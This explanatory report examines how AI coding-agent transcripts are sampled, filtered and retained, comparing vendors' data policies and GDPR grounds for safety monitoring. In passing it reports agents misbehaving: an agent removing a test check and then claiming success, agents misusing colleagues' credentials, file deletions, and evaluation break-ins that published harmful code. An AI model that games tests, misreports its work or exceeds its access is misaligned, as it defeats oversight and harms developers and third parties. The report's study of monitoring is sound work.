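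Catching all three incidents is far less likely. The chance of picking at least one of the four related runs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and each of the other two incidents has a 10% chance of being caught. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.3%.

| Share of runs reviewed | Chance of catching at least one bad run | Chance of catching a given single-run incident | Chance of catching all three incidents |
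|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 47% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 23% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 81% |

The incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published harmful code, was a single run, so a 10% sample would have had a 90% chance of missing it. The fourth incident was also a single run. Including it raises the sample's chance of catching at least one run to 52% but lowers its chance of catching every incident to about 0.03%.

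How much this matters depends on whether the company can search more transcripts after the first discovery. If it stores every transcript and reads 10%, finding one bad run can prompt it to search the rest, so the 47% is the relevant figure. A company that collects only 10% has no other transcripts to search. Storing every transcript and reading a sample keeps a full search possible, but it protects privacy less than collecting only a sample because the unread transcripts can leak.

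### Collecting where trouble is likely

A company can improve these odds by choosing sessions that show some sign of trouble. The initial filter in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts passed 1.9% of them to Claude for review, including all four known incidents. A random sample of the same size would have had a 13% chance of including at least one of the seven bad runs, and about a one in two million chance of including all four incidents.

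This comparison somewhat overstates how well the filter works, because by then Anthropic knew what kind of incident it was looking for. The July search, which missed the fourth incident, was also targeted. It covered cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic explains that it used an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

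An imperfect filter can still greatly reduce the number of sessions a reviewer has to read. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and a filter flags 2% of all sessions, including 80% of the bad ones. One in 250 flagged sessions then contains misbehaviour, so a reviewer needs to read about 750 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 30,000 sessions chosen at random.

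The privacy benefit depends on where the filter runs. Anthropic could search its own evaluation runs because it already had them. For customers' sessions, a vendor could build the filter into the tool and run it on the developer's machine, so that unflagged sessions never leave for this purpose. In the altered online-shop session, a simple rule would flag an edit that removes a check from a test, followed by a pass and a claim of success. The tool could then ask the developer whether she wants to send that session. She might say no, which would bring back some of the selection bias, but she would no longer have to notice the problem herself.

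This approach would suit file deletions particularly well because Sottiaux's description is nearly specific enough to use as a rule: full access, no sandbox, and a command that redefines the home directory. A vendor could collect only those sessions, or even only those commands.

Employers can do something similar with records they hold themselves. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's security team handles alerts. Ordinary security software reports that a process has started, a file has changed or a program has tried to connect to the network, but it doesn't explain why. When an alert involves Codex, an AI system analyzes the corresponding Codex logs, including the original request, the approvals and the tool results. The security team uses this analysis to decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something more serious. This limits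 which sessions are read closely, but OpenAI still collects logs from everyone because they have to exist before an alert occurs.

A filter also needs checking, because nobody reads the sessions it doesn't flag. In the example with the 2% filter, about one in 49,000 unflagged sessions contains misbehaviour. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the vendor would need a random sample of about 147,000 unflagged sessions, nearly five times as many as it would have needed without a filter. A sample of 3,000 is more practical, but finding no misbehaviour in it would show only that the rate among unflagged sessions is probably below one in 1,000. That limit is ten times the overall rate in the example, so even a filter that missed every bad session would usually pass the check.

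## How to read coding agents' published data policies

What a vendor may do with a developer's transcripts depends on her account, her settings and what she has agreed to in the tool's dialogs. The rules are scattered across documentation, help articles and contracts, and vendors revise them often. The table compares five agents. Months in brackets show when the terms were current and refer to 2026 unless another year is given. A dash marks a point that the sources for that column don't cover.

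The Claude Code and Codex columns are based on the vendors' pages and Codex's public source code. The last column is less reliable because it relies on a January post by Data Leverage for Google's Gemini CLI, and on Arize's July comparison, *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, for GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Arize makes software for recording what agents do.

| | Claude Code, personal | Claude Code, business and API | Codex, personal | Codex, business and API | Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor |
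|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Timings, reliability and usage, without code or file paths; separate error reports (May) | The same; off by default through cloud hosts (May) | Anonymous usage and health data, without commands or patches (May) | The same (May) | — |
| Feedback bundle | `/feedback`: whole conversation with code. Survey: conversation, subagents' transcripts and raw log (May) | The same; `/feedback` off by default through cloud hosts (May) | Category and optional note; with consent, detailed logs and the session file (spring) | The same (spring) | — |
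| Redaction of the bundle | `/feedback`: none stated. Survey: known key and token patterns (May) | The same (May) | None in the upload code (spring) | The same (spring) | — |
| Retention of feedback | `/feedback`: 5 years. Survey: up to 6 months (May) | The same (May) | None stated; OpenAI removed a 90-day promise from the dialog (autumn 2025) | The same (autumn 2025) | — |
| Retention of ordinary sessions | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training (May) | 30 days, or none with ZDR (May) | Until the user deletes them (July) | API: up to 30 days in abuse logs (November). Enterprise: adjustable (June) | Cursor: none by model providers in Privacy Mode (July) |
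| Training on ordinary sessions | Only if the user allows it, apart from flagged sessions (June) | Only if the customer opts in (May) | Yes, unless the user opts out (November) | Only if the customer opts in (November) | Copilot: yes on personal plans unless the user opts out, no on business plans. Cursor: yes, unless Privacy Mode is on (July). Gemini CLI: depends on the account (January) |
| Human review | Staff may look at what the user shares (May) | The same (May) | The Codex team receives what the user shares (autumn 2025) | API: depends on the retention arrangement (November) | Gemini CLI: reviewers may see some users' data (January) |
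| How to switch it off | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING`, `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND`, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY`; training in account settings (May) | The same variables; training already off (May) | Telemetry: `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` (May). Feedback: a configuration setting (January). Training: two settings (November) | The same for telemetry and feedback; training already off (November) | Copilot: training setting. Cursor: Privacy Mode (July) |
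| Can the user delete one session? | Web sessions: yes. Local sessions: no documented control (May) | API: no (September). Team and Enterprise: yes, from the visible history (March) | Yes, in the ChatGPT app (July) | — | Gemini CLI: Data Leverage found no way to (January) |

### Claude Code: four ways to treat one session

Suppose the developer at the online shop has a personal Claude plan and ran her session on June 1, 2026. The coding agent has already sent the database password and Ingrid Solheim's email address to Anthropic in its inference traffic. How long Anthropic keeps them depends on her settings and on what she does next, according to the terms it published in May.

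| What she does | Anthropic keeps that copy until about | Can Anthropic train models on that copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with training off | July 1, 2026 | No |
| Nothing, with training on | June 1, 2031 | Yes |
| Shares the transcript after the satisfaction survey | December 1, 2026 | No |
| Runs `/feedback` | June 1, 2031 | Unclear |

The last two rows describe extra copies. If she has training turned on and shares a transcript after the survey, Anthropic can't train on the shared copy but can still train on the ordinary one.

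Claude Code's survey has better privacy terms than `/feedback` on every point that Anthropic documents. It masks recognisable keys, keeps the transcript for a tenth as long and rules out using it for training. The rating itself doesn't include any of the session. But a developer can't open the survey when she has a fault to report, so she will probably use `/feedback`. That command can also create a public issue in Claude Code's repository.

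Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the company trains on `/feedback` reports. It reserves the right to use them to "improve our products and services", which could include training. *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's help article for personal accounts, says the company may train on conversations that users rate with the thumbs buttons, after unlinking them from the user's ID, but doesn't mention `/feedback`. For business accounts, Anthropic doesn't specify whether sending a feedback report counts as opting in to training. A cautious personal user would assume that training is possible.

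No single one of these settings stops Claude Code from sending all of this data. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops the metrics and the survey, but not error reports or `/feedback`. `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` stops all four. Neither setting stops the safety check that Claude Code runs before fetching a web page. That check sends Anthropic the site's hostname, but not the full address or the page, so a company with confidential internal hostnames has to disable it separately.

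Companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry have different defaults. Metrics, error reports and `/feedback` are normally off, but the survey is on. Anthropic lists three conditions under which the survey never asks for a transcript: the organisation has ZDR, its policy disables product feedback, or someone has set the nonessential-traffic variable. Using a cloud host isn't on the list. An employer who chose Bedrock to keep code away from Anthropic should disable the survey, because a developer who selects "Yes" might otherwise send Anthropic a whole transcript.

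Zero data retention for Claude Code requires a Claude for Enterprise plan, and it doesn't cover the models for which Anthropic requires 30-day retention. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a company that creates a second organisation for a new team has to request it again. Enterprise customers can also set a custom retention period, according to Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?*, and OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists similar controls for its Enterprise plan.

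### How Anthropic's terms changed

In August 2025, Anthropic promised in the same documentation to store feedback transcripts "for only 30 days" because they could be sensitive, and not to train generative models on them. By that autumn, Anthropic had extended the period to 5 years in its *Data policies* and removed both the promise about training and a list of safeguards that included restricted access to session data.

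Neither version explains which period applies to feedback that users had already sent. A developer who reported a bug in August 2025 can't tell from the later page whether Anthropic deleted her transcript in September or still has it.

Anthropic was clearer about a related change. Until August 28, 2025, it didn't train on Claude Code sessions by default. It then asked personal users to choose whether to allow training, and gave existing users until October 8 to decide. The choice applied only to new or resumed sessions. Developers often resume sessions with coding agents, though, and Anthropic may use the entire related conversation. A developer who allows training and then resumes last month's session may therefore be allowing training on last month's work too.

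Some changes favoured users. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't encrypt Claude Code data at rest (on its servers' disks). By May 2026, it encrypted that data and had stopped sending operational metrics to Statsig, an outside company. Neither 2025 version includes the request for a transcript after the survey, or the redaction and ban on training that come with it.

The terms kept changing after May. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a help article that also covers Claude Code on personal plans, still gave 5 years for feedback in July 2026. In October 2025, the article also stated that Anthropic kept sessions for up to 30 days if the user didn't allow training, but that sentence was gone by July. In the July version, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days only for conversations that the user deletes. For everything else, it says that it keeps personal data for as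 long as reasonably necessary. Anthropic may have changed only the wording and not the policy, since the Claude Code documentation still had the 30-day figure in May.

The July article also says that Anthropic keeps training data in a "de-identified format" but doesn't explain what that involves. Detaching a transcript from an account would be easy but would leave many identifying details in the text. The online-shop session would still contain `/home/mlind/northgate-shop` and Ingrid Solheim's name.

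### What Codex attaches to a report

Codex's client is open source, and its code is more informative about `/feedback` than OpenAI's documentation. A revision from autumn 2025 by OpenAI set up the following steps:

1. The user types `/feedback` and picks a category, such as "bug" or "bad result".
2. Codex asks "Upload logs?"
3. The user can add a note. Enter sends the report and Escape cancels it.

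If the user agrees to upload logs, Codex attaches a log of the program's activity and the session file, which contains the conversation. The spring 2026 version keeps up to 4 MiB of recent log entries for these uploads, roughly four million characters, and records them at the most detailed level regardless of the user's logging setting. Codex can also attach connectivity diagnostics, such as the address of a custom server, which a company might consider confidential.

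The report goes to Sentry, the same outside company that receives Claude Code's error reports. The code that assembles the upload doesn't remove secrets, so the report would include `heron-5521-quay` unless another part of Codex removes it earlier.

The revision also changed what happens when the user answers "No". Previously, Codex uploaded nothing and only displayed a link for opening a public issue. Since the revision, it has sent the category, the note, the version number and the session's ID. The ID may help OpenAI's engineers find whatever part of the conversation the company still holds.

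In the old dialog, OpenAI also warned that the logs might include the full conversation, with prompts, tool calls and results. It promised to keep them for 90 days and use them only for troubleshooting, and it gave the log's location so that the user could read it first. The revision left only one line about sharing the session logs with the team for troubleshooting. This doesn't show that OpenAI now keeps reports for longer, but users could no longer learn the retention period from the dialog.

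OpenAI's written documentation doesn't supply the missing information. *Codex Telemetry* (2026), which OpenAI added to the repository in January and later deleted, confirmed that Codex sends feedback only after the user runs the command and approves sending it. It mentioned the logs but not the session file, which the code had been attaching since the previous autumn. The current instructions, in OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, only tell users to follow the prompts to include logs or diagnostics.

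The deleted file also described Codex's exports of logs and metrics as off by default. By May, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* described a separate stream of anonymous metrics that Codex sends by default. They include the name of the internal tool the agent used, such as `shell`, but not the command it ran. An employer who had checked only the January file would have missed these metrics.

### Who has to opt out of training

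OpenAI uses Codex sessions from personal accounts for training unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies to new conversations. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes two controls. "Improve the model for everyone" covers conversations and Codex tasks, and "Include environments", in the Codex settings, covers additional context from the environments in which Codex works. Changing the first doesn't change the second, so a careful user has to check both.

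OpenAI may still train on some sessions after a user opts out. If she rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In the online-shop session, a thumbs up on the closing message would cover the earlier turns containing the password and the customer's address, although OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. OpenAI gives the thumbs buttons only as an example of feedback, so the rule might also apply to `/feedback`. OpenAI may also train on a personal user's sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if she has opted out.

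GitHub made a similar change to Copilot's defaults. According to Arize, GitHub announced in March 2026 that from April 24 it would train on prompts, outputs and code snippets from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. A developer on one of these plans who had checked Copilot's terms in February and changed no settings would have had their data included in training. GitHub's contracts exempt Business and Enterprise customers.

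Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions when its Privacy Mode is off. Privacy Mode is free, and Cursor has agreements with its model providers that they will retain nothing when it is on. If a user turns on indexing, which helps the agent search a project, Cursor can also upload code that the current task doesn't need. It uploads the code in pieces, converts it into numerical representations and discards the text.

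Data Leverage found in January that Gemini CLI's training terms depended on the type of account. It quotes Google's advice to individuals not to submit confidential information, or any data they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is workable for a chatbot, where the user decides what to type, but much harder to follow with a coding agent, which chooses many of the files it opens.

### Can a personal user delete one session?

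Data Leverage also criticized the major coding agents because none let personal users delete individual transcripts from the vendor's servers. If an agent had read a private file by mistake, the user could either delete her whole account or turn off training and wait for the retention period to end. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also had no page showing users which transcripts the vendor held.

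**The complaint about deletion is now partly out of date for Codex.** In April, a user of OpenAI's forum was still asking for a way to delete threads instead of archiving them, in *Codex App Needs a Real Delete Thread Feature*. A test version of the command-line program added deletion on June 13, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.140.0-alpha.4* (2026). By July, OpenAI had published *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. The user archives a chat, then deletes it in the settings, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for conversations that it may use for training and has already de-identified, and data it has to keep for security, safety or legal reasons.

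Users may still be unable to delete Codex Cloud sessions, which run on OpenAI's machines. In June, a user called zorimo could archive these sessions in a browser but not delete them, and started the forum thread *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*. OpenAI's representative replied that the deletion policy was still under discussion and later passed the request to the product engineers. The July instructions cover only the ChatGPT app.

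Data Leverage's fallback of turning training off and waiting for deletion doesn't work for Codex chats saved in a ChatGPT account. Data Leverage assumed that OpenAI would delete these chats after 30 days, but under the July terms OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes them. By contrast, a personal Claude Code session with training off should expire by itself.

**For local Claude Code sessions, the complaint seems to stand.** In May, Anthropic described a way to delete individual sessions run on the web, but none for sessions run on the user's own machine. Deleting the log in `~/.claude/projects/` removes only the local copy. In a July help article, Anthropic promised that personal users can delete conversations at any time, but this refers to the chat history, and Data Leverage had found no page that listed local sessions. API customers cannot delete individual items either, as Anthropic's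 *Can you delete data that I sent via API?* confirmed in September.

In January, Data Leverage found no way to delete a Gemini CLI session. It reports that deletion is impossible for free users because Google anonymises their data and can no longer tell whose it is.

A delete button can also do less than users expect. Agent Client Protocol's *Session Delete stabilized* (2026) announced that a standard method for other programs to tell an agent to delete a session became stable in June. The method guarantees only that the session disappears from future lists, and each agent's maker decides whether to erase the data. A feedback bundle is a separate copy, and OpenAI's instructions for deleting a Codex chat don't mention it.

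In the online-shop session, deletion matters more for the customer's details than for the password. The developer can change the password, which makes every stored copy useless, but she can't change Ingrid Solheim's name or email address.

### Questions to ask of any policy

- **Which account is the developer signed in to?** Codex users who sign in with a ChatGPT account come under either ChatGPT's consumer terms or a business agreement, depending on the account, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. If the shop's developer uses her personal plan at work, the shop's code comes under her personal terms and her training setting.
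- **Which copy does the retention period cover?** A period for ordinary sessions may not cover feedback or flagged content. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a personal user's session as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the session for up to 2 years and the classification scores for up to 7. Cursor may also store flagged prompts for investigation, even in Privacy Mode.
- **Does the setting stop the vendor from receiving the data, storing it or training on it?** Turning off training at OpenAI, for example, leaves saved chats where they are.
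- **Who can read it?** For some API customers whose ZDR doesn't extend to a particular model, OpenAI has one arrangement that bars human review unless the law requires it, and another that lets staff read flagged content. Employers may have access as well. OpenAI makes records of Codex use, including on developers' own machines, available to organisations through its Compliance API.
- **Does a new version apply to data the vendor already holds?** Anthropic answered this for training in 2025 but not for feedback.
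- **Which document governs when two differ?** Normally a signed contract takes precedence over a help page. Anthropic refers readers of its Claude Code documentation to its commercial or consumer terms for full details.

The last question is often hard to settle, because the specific figures tend to be in documentation and help articles, which a vendor can edit at any time. A business can ask to have the figures written into its contract. A personal user usually can't negotiate, but she can save a dated copy of the page and plan for the less favourable version. If she has turned off training in Claude Code, she can reasonably expect Anthropic to delete an ordinary session after 30 days, but she shouldn't let the agent read anything that would cause serious harm if Anthropic kept it longer.

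## Finding a lawful ground for collecting personal data

A vendor's published policy on transcripts may include practices that the law doesn't allow. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any processing of personal data, including collecting, storing and reading it. Suppose the online shop is in the EU and its coding agent comes from an American vendor. The GDPR applies to the shop, and generally to the vendor too if the vendor offers its service to people in the EU.

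### Whose data is in the transcript

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Ingrid Solheim's name and email address clearly qualify. So does much of the rest of the transcript, because `/home/mlind` points to the developer and the messages and commands record her work. The database password isn't about anyone, so on its own it probably isn't personal data, although leaking it could expose thousands of customers.

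Masking Solheim's name and address may not be enough, because the log would still contain `order 8812 failed` and the shop can look up who placed that order. The vendor probably can't. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the identifying details replaced isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The same masked line could therefore be personal data for the shop but not for the vendor. This is of limited help to the vendor, because the transcript is still linked to the developer's account.

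### When the vendor becomes a controller

The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for the controller and must follow its documented instructions. If the developer uses the shop's business account, the shop is normally the controller and the vendor its processor.

A processor that decides to use personal data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. For example, the vendor becomes a controller if it searches business customers' sessions to study how often its models misbehave.

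| What happens to the session | The shop's role | The vendor's role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes the test through a business account | Controller | Processor |
| The vendor runs a misuse check that the shop ordered | Controller | Processor |
| The vendor studies misbehaviour across all its customers | Controller for its decision to permit this | Controller for the study |
| The developer uses her personal account for the shop's work | Controller of its customers' data | Usually controller |

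The vendor then needs its own ground for the study, and the shop needs one for letting the vendor use the data this way. France's regulator, the CNIL, said in 2022 guidance that the vendor's customer, here the shop, must check whether the new use is compatible with the original one and permit it in writing. A general clause that lets the vendor "improve its services" with everything it receives is unlikely to show that the shop made that check.

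The last row of the table describes a common problem. The shop has no processor contract covering the developer's personal account, so she has passed its customers' data, possibly without the shop's knowledge, to an outside company that uses it under its own terms.

### Three grounds for three purposes

Of the GDPR's six possible grounds, the relevant ones here are mostly consent, contract and legitimate interests. In its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, stresses that each purpose needs its own ground and that the controller must choose it before processing starts. A vendor that collects a session to fix a bug can't treat the ground for doing so as also covering training.

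| Purpose | Consent | Contract | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault that the developer reported | Works for the developer's own data | Possible if she is the customer and the repair needs the data | Usually strong |
| Look for misbehaviour | Possible, but refusals bias the sample | Weak | Plausible for a narrow search |
| Train a model | Possible for the developer's own data | Very weak | Contested |

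The contract ground covers only processing that is necessary for a contract with the person whose data it is, so an agreement between the shop and the vendor doesn't cover the developer or Solheim. Solheim has a contract with the shop, but the shop can deliver her order without showing her email address to a coding agent. A developer who pays for her own account has a contract with the vendor, but the EDPB has generally rejected contract as a ground for processing data to improve a service, because the provider can usually deliver the service without that processing.

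A vendor might also rely on the ground for legal obligations. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specifically require them to read customers' coding sessions, so a vendor would have trouble showing that the law obliged it to do so.

That leaves consent and legitimate interests for most collections. Consent fits better when a developer reports a fault, because she is present, knows roughly what went wrong and can decide whether to share the session.

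### What makes a consent prompt valid

Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For a coding agent, this means roughly the following:

| Requirement | In a prompt for transcripts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusable | "No" sends nothing, and the agent keeps working | The agent stops until the developer agrees |
| Specific | Separate choices for fixing faults, safety research and training | One button covers all three |
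| Informed | Who receives the session, what it contains and why they want it | "Help us improve" |
| Unambiguous | The developer actively selects "Send" | A setting that is on by default |
| Reversible | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing | She has to write to a privacy office |

A satisfaction rating isn't consent to share a session. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up means that the answer was good, and may not know that the click covers the whole conversation. Claude Code's survey handles this reasonably well by asking about the transcript separately from the rating. OpenAI's rule is that it may train on an entire conversation after a thumbs up or down. It would be hard to defend such a rating as consent, though OpenAI could try to rely on legitimate interests instead.

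Codex's feedback dialog is less clear-cut because answering "No" to "Upload logs?" still sends a short report. This is probably fine if the user understands that "No" refers only to the logs and that Escape cancels the report, but the dialog could easily make this clearer.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably that consent is informed, because the developer may not know what the agent has read. A better prompt for the online-shop session might read:

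> Send this session to our engineers so they can fix the fault you reported? It includes your messages, `config/test.env` and 40 lines of `logs/orders.log`, which may contain customers' names. The coding-agent team can read it. We will delete it after 90 days and not train models on it. You can withdraw it in Settings.

The choices would be "Send", "Don't send" and "Look at it first". The tool already has the list of files, so generating this text wouldn't be difficult. Detecting customers' names in a log is harder, but even a warning that the log might contain them would help.

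Consent is a poor ground when an employer wants a developer's transcripts for its own audits, because European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The developer has less reason to fear refusing the agent's vendor, but she may not have authority to give it her employer's code.

### The legitimate-interests test, step by step

Under the legitimate interests ground, a controller can process personal data without consent if it or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people concerned don't override it. The controller must assess these conditions and document its reasoning beforehand. The EDPB's guidelines explain how to do this. According to *GDPR* (2024), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but organisations in the EU follow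 them widely. They also appear to still be a consultation draft, since the EDPB listed no later version in April 2026.

Take a vendor that wants to run a monitor over customers' sessions to find agents that use credentials they have no business using.

#### Is the interest legitimate?

The interest has to be lawful, precisely described, and real at the time of the processing. In the EDPB's examples, "for the greater good of society" is too vague a reason for a neighbourhood group to install cameras, and a possible new magazine is too speculative a reason for a newspaper to build a database of former subscribers.

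By the same reasoning, "making AI safe" would be too vague, and storing every transcript in case researchers later find a use for it would be too speculative. Detecting agents that misuse credentials is much more specific. The problem is also real, since Lim and Neo found agents using a colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of their audits.

The interest must also belong to the vendor or to specific third parties. The EDPB treats the interests of society at large as separate, and these mostly fall under other grounds. A vendor would therefore do better to rely on its own interest in selling an agent that stays within its authority than on the public's interest in safe AI. The Court of Justice has accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, so this part of the test shouldn't be the main obstacle.

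#### Is the processing necessary?

If the vendor could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by a less intrusive method, it has to use that method, because the processing must be necessary, not just useful. This requirement is closely related to data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that a controller may process only the data it needs for its purpose.

To find misused credentials, a monitor needs the developer's instructions, the commands, and perhaps the names of the files the agent opened. It rarely needs the credential itself, and it doesn't need Solheim's address. A vendor that kept complete sessions for this purpose would have to explain why masked ones wouldn't be enough.

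The vendor can also rely on the words "just as effectively". A random sample can easily miss a single bad session, so it is less effective than a full search at finding rare misbehaviour. This is a decent argument for letting an automated monitor scan every session, but it doesn't show that the vendor needs to store every session afterwards or have staff read the unflagged ones.

#### Do the individuals' interests override it?

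The vendor then has to weigh its interest against the effect on the people in the transcripts. The EDPB's factors include how private the data is, how many people it covers, whether the controller combines it with other data, and what could happen to someone as a result. A developer could face discipline if the vendor passed a flag to her employer. She might also avoid asking the agent certain questions if she felt constantly watched, and the EDPB counts this chilling effect as a harm.

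People's reasonable expectations are often decisive. Neither a privacy notice nor other companies' practices settle what those expectations are. The EDPB, following the Court of Justice, gives the example of a social network whose users couldn't reasonably expect it to use data from on and off the network for personalised advertising, or even for improving the product. A coding agent's user is in a different position, because she knows the vendor's model is reading her files. She might expect automated checks for misuse, but she would probably be surprised to learn that an engineer had read her session out of general curiosity about the model.

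If the balancing test goes against the vendor, the vendor can add safeguards and repeat the test. Only safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires count, which rules out measures such as securing the data and leaving out what the vendor doesn't need. The vendor could, for example, let any customer opt out without giving a reason, whereas the GDPR normally lets people object to this kind of processing only on grounds relating to their particular situation.

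### Reusing a bundle, and what it might contain

Suppose the developer sends a feedback bundle about the failing test, and the vendor later wants to use it for training. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller can't reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. To judge compatibility under the GDPR, the controller considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context of the collection, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. Using the bundle to confirm that the repair works would be compatible. Training a general model is much further from the original purpose, and if the developer consented only to troubleshooting, the vendor should ask for her consent again.

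The GDPR prohibits processing data about things like health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one of these exceptions, but legitimate interests are not. For such data, a vendor therefore needs both an ordinary ground and an exception.

This rule could be a serious obstacle to collecting transcripts. If the log had included products as well as names, it could have shown that Solheim had ordered medicine. In October 2024, the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy medicines online are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription. The EDPB adds that one sensitive item makes a whole dataset sensitive, particularly if the controller collects everything together and can't separate the items at that point. This holds even if the vendor wasn't looking for health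 data.

On a strict reading, a single line in a log could remove the vendor's lawful ground for collecting the entire transcript. A vendor that processes millions of sessions will almost certainly collect some lines like this. Filtering before collection would reduce the problem, but no filter will catch everything, and it is unclear how much accidental collection the law allows.

A controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment when its plans are likely to create a high risk to people. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Large-scale monitoring of developers, with new technology and some sensitive data, has several features that regulators associate with high risk, so a vendor or employer planning to collect transcripts this way should assume that it needs an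 assessment. If the risk is still high after the planned measures, the controller must consult its regulator before starting.

### People who never saw a prompt

Solheim can't consent to something she doesn't know about, and the developer can't consent for her, so the shop needs another lawful ground for using her data. It could probably rely on its legitimate interest in keeping its ordering system working, and it can use a processor for this without asking each customer. But it still has to minimise the data. Sending real orders to an AI company to find a port number is hard to justify when a search for the number, or a log of invented orders, would have worked just as well.

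The vendor's position is weaker if it wants Solheim's data for its own purposes. The EDPB considers whether people have a relationship with the controller when assessing what they expect, and distinguishes customers from non-customers. Solheim bought something from a shop and has no reason to expect that her name will end up in an AI company's safety research, let alone its training data.

A controller that gets someone's personal data from another source normally has to inform them. It is exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it then has to protect the person's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information. A vendor could reasonably argue that emailing everyone named in its customers' files would take disproportionate effort, and would require it to search those files for names. A public notice would technically satisfy the exception,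 but Solheim would have to guess that it might concern her.

This also weakens her right to object, because someone who doesn't know that a company has her data won't ask the company to stop using it. Keeping third parties' data out of the collection is the most useful protection for them, and an opt-out in the developer's settings protects them very little.

### Can legitimate interests support safety monitoring?

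The argument in favour starts from the selection bias in relying on consent or users' reports. The people monitoring could protect, such as the owner of a misused credential, often aren't users. Under the GDPR's recitals, strictly necessary and proportionate processing for network and information security can be a legitimate interest, and the EDPB's plain-language summary, *Legitimate interest* (2024), includes safety and security among the possible uses. If the vendor already has the session on its servers to run the model, an automated check that keeps nothing unless it finds something adds fairly little intrusion.

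However, although the best-documented incidents show that agents can do serious harm, they don't show that vendors need to read customers' sessions without asking to prevent it. Anthropic found the break-ins in its own evaluation runs, which it could search without reading any customer's session. OpenAI learned of the file deletions from users' reports. Monitoring also affects people like Solheim, who don't expect it and have no practical way to object. And a company that stores transcripts for safety will be tempted to use them for other purposes, such as training.

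There is no known case that only customer monitoring could have caught, but this is weak evidence that monitoring is unnecessary, since nobody would find such a case without looking. A vendor could start with a small pilot on masked sessions and expand it only if it finds something that users had missed.

Legitimate interests could plausibly support a narrow, automated search of traffic the vendor already holds, if the vendor discards unflagged sessions and lets customers refuse. The case for keeping complete transcripts for future, unspecified safety research is much weaker. Not keeping them has a real drawback, since the fourth of Anthropic's break-ins came to light seven months after it happened.

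### Why telemetry can need consent without personal data

A vendor that passes the legitimate-interests test may still need consent to fetch data from the developer's machine. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie rule, separately requires consent to store information on a user's device or access information already there. It exempts storage or access that is solely for transmitting a communication or strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

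The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) interpret the rule very broadly. The rule covers any information, personal or not, because it aims to protect the device as part of the user's private sphere. It also protects companies' devices. Information counts as stored even if it is only in the machine's working memory, however briefly. A company gains access when it distributes software that then contacts a server automatically, as telemetry software does.

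| What leaves the machine | Strictly necessary for what the user asked? | Consent needed on the EDPB's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| File contents that the model needs for the task | Yes | No |
| Anonymous counts of which features people use | No | Probably |
| Automatic crash reports | Usually not | Probably |
| A feedback bundle | Only for the report itself | Yes, and a clear prompt can obtain it |
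| A saved transcript, for safety research | No | Yes |

The second row is surprising because collecting data may require consent even where the GDPR might not apply. A count of how often people use `/feedback` may reveal nothing about any individual, but the software still has to read the number from the device and send it. Whether that requires consent depends on what the data is for. A timing that the server needs to complete a request is exempt, but the same timing sent to help plan next year's product probably isn't.

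Codex and personal installations of Claude Code send metrics by default. This is difficult to reconcile with the EDPB's reading, because the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. A vendor could argue that some metrics are strictly necessary to run the service reliably, or that the board reads the rule too broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns of unintended consequences and notes that the board made only minimal changes when it revised the guidelines in October 2024. Regulators have mostly used the rule against advertising trackers, so the risk of a fine over a coding agent's crash reports is probably low for now.

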